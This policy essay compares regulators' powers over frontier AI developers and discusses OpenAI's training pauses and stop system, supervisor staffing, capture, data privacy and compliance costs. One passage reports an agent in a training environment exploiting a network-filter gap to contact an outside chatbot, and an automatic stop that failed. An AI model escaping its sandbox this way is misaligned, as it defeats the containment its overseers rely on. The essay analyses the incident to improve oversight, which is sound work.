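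Filling those gaps would not solve the problem of jurisdiction. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside the reach of British law. Britain could stop such a company from selling a model to British customers, but not from training it abroad. So the committee is also collecting evidence on how Britain could promote a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency.

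British regulators have powers over AI in their own fields, such as data protection and finance. But *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) finds that no single body coordinates them and that the law gives developers far too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems. The government has not committed to new powers. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

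| Power over a frontier developer | European Commission | US Federal Trade Commission | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel documents | Yes | Yes, to investigate unfair or deceptive conduct | No |
| Test a model | Yes | No specific power | Only if the developer agrees |
| Require a fix | Yes, on conditions | By settlement, or by an order after a trial | No |
| Stop a model | Yes, within the EU market | By settlement, or by an order after a trial | No |
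| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule | No |

### What OpenAI can stop in 35 seconds

A developer can act much faster than any of these authorities. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after finding that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing at that point. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

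The second pause followed a failure. On 20 September, an agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

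OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume work once it had confirmed its repairs and run further simulated attacks, but would not continue training the model involved.

The company has since built a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system breaks down. This design is sensible because an attacker or model that disabled the system would also stop the jobs.

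The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the job. In the September incident, someone who made that decision as soon as they acknowledged the alert could have stopped the agent about 16 minutes after its first query, instead of after roughly two hours and 40 minutes. Noticing the problem would have taken 15 of those 16 minutes, so faster detection would now help more than a faster shutdown. The description covers only OpenAI's research systems, so it is not evidence that the company could withdraw a public product in 35 seconds.

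A legal order takes far longer. By 6 December, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had spent about eight weeks waiting for or reading the companies' replies and had not opened a formal case. Some of this delay protects the companies' right to a fair procedure. An earlier draft of the EU's rules allowed interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, but someone would still have to write the order and a lawyer would have to read it.

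So the law should make sure in advance that developers can stop their own systems, rather than rely on an official to stop them during an emergency. A supervisor could require every large developer to have a switch like OpenAI's. To test it, the supervisor could phone without notice, name a harmless job, and time how long the developer takes to stop it.

Restarting a suspended model, by contrast, is rarely urgent, so a supervisor with the power to keep it switched off could take a week to examine the repairs. OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough, and it had a commercial reason to resume early. An official order might also protect developers that want to slow down together. TechSpot links an antitrust lawsuit against OpenAI and Anthropic to public statements by their heads supporting a slowdown. The antitrust risk is smaller when a public authority requires the pause.

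### Staff, borders and supervisors' own AI

Legal powers are of little use without people who can judge the evidence. Suppose a demand for documents produces 200,000, of which 200 are important. A lawyer who reads 50 an hour would need 4,000 hours, or more than two working years. An AI system that flagged 90% of the important documents and 1% of the others would leave 2,178 to read, which would take about 44 hours.

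But the system would also miss 20 important documents, and the supervisor would struggle to notice this. Only about one in 10,000 of the unflagged documents would be important, so a random check of 1,000 of them would probably find none. The supervisor should instead plant some documents that it knows to be important and count how many the system flags.

Supervisors have other reasons to use AI. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to make financial crises faster and more intense, since algorithms can react in minutes where people took days. They argue that financial authorities need their own AI systems, direct links to banks' AI systems, and emergency lending that starts automatically. Cecchetti and colleagues, the advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, also want supervisors to have more staff and computing resources. In January 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct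 Authority opened the Mills Review to study AI in retail finance, including how regulators would have to change.

Direct links to banks' AI systems could let a central bank ask 20 of them how they would react to a fall in a certain bond's price, and learn within minutes that all of them would sell. But asking could also trigger the sell-off if the systems treated the question as a sign that the bond was in trouble. The central bank could hide its concern by asking about many bonds at once.

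A supervisor that rents its AI from a company it supervises has two further problems. It may be sending confidential evidence to a company it is investigating. And if the model fails, the supervisor loses its tools just when the firms it supervises lose theirs. Running an open-weight model on government computers solves both problems, though that model may be less capable.

A supervisor starts from what firms tell it, however good its tools are. The EU can fine a developer for false or misleading answers, and inspectors or outside experts can check a sample of the answers. Supervisors struggle to keep enough experts when developers pay far more. Several countries could share a team of experts, which would examine a developer on behalf of them all, and each government could then use its own legal powers.

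Experience in banking suggests that such arrangements weaken in a crisis. When the Belgian-Dutch bank Fortis collapsed in 2008, the governments first agreed on a joint rescue, but within a week the Dutch state had bought the Dutch business separately. The euro area later gave the European Central Bank direct authority over its largest banks. The main AI countries are very unlikely to accept a common supervisor soon, so they should at least agree on who contacts whom when a model has to be stopped.

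### Keeping the supervisor independent

The case for a strong supervisor is that somebody has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a developer profits from taking that risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that such decisions must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. But officials can serve the wrong interests too, and a body that can suspend a company's main product needs limits on its power.

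Courts provide one check on the supervisor. In 2022, an EU court annulled the €1.06 billion fine that the European Commission had imposed on the chip maker Intel in 2009, along with most of the findings behind it. A higher court upheld that judgment in 2024. The check worked, but it took 15 years, which is too long for a start-up whose model has been suspended. Suspensions should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the supervisor persuades a judge to extend them.

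Capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the industry it oversees, is harder for a court to correct. An official may hope for a job at a developer, or hear its point of view every day. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the MP Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's plans to take a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She saw "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. ARIA is not a supervisor, but a supervisor would recruit from the same small group of people.

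A second supervisor may be a better safeguard than the usual waiting period between jobs in supervision and industry. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors' leniency was associated with more bank failures. The study did not find that officials' hopes of a job in banking explained the difference, so a waiting period alone would probably not have removed it. Two agencies that took turns supervising AI systems could reveal a similar gap, though few countries have enough experts to staff even one.

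### Protecting the data

A supervisor with detailed records of how people use AI could help a government watch its critics. Even if a law restricts the records to supervision, a later government can change that law. Congress suspended the confidentiality of American census records in 1942, and the Census Bureau then gave the authorities information about Japanese Americans. The most reliable defence is not to collect people's conversations.

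When officials need personal records, controls on each search can help. A court found that the FBI had improperly searched an intelligence database about 278,000 times. The bureau then changed its software and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. Its searches for information about Americans fell from about 2.9 million to 119,000 in a year, although a single hacking investigation accounted for much of the 2.9 million.

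For most purposes, a supervisor needs only totals. The Census Bureau protected its 2020 results with differential privacy, which adds random numbers to totals, and still published usable figures for states and large cities. The figures for very small areas became less accurate, but a supervisor of AI systems could usually accept that loss.

Trade secrets need different protection, since a developer's parameters could be worth billions to a thief and government systems are not always safe. In 2016, hackers broke into the American securities regulator's filing system, and traders made at least $4.1 million from unpublished company results. The supervisor can reduce the risk of theft by examining the parameters at the developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions.

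Similarly, chemical weapons inspectors can set their instruments to show only whether a banned substance is present, not what else a factory makes. Inspectors have visited thousands of industrial sites since 1997, so companies seem willing to accept this. It is harder to do the same for AI because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities to program into the instrument.

### Costs that favour large developers

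If supervision costs every developer €2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion and 4% for one that earns €50 million. Large companies may therefore come to like rules that keep out smaller rivals. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that a week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated.

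The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, as California and New York do by applying the heavier duties only to firms above a revenue threshold. Exemptions save small firms money, but they can discourage growth. Many French companies stop at 49 employees because extra rules apply from 50. Phasing duties in gradually would weaken the incentive to stay small.

An exemption can also go too far. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold at which the strictest bank rules automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed, and the Federal Reserve, in its review, partly blamed the lighter rules for its supervisors' slow response. An AI supervisor should therefore base exemptions on what a model can do and how many firms depend on it, as well as on its developer's revenue. A developer with 40 employees may need little supervision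 while it sells a photo-editing tool, but much more once 5,000 pharmacies order medicines through its model.
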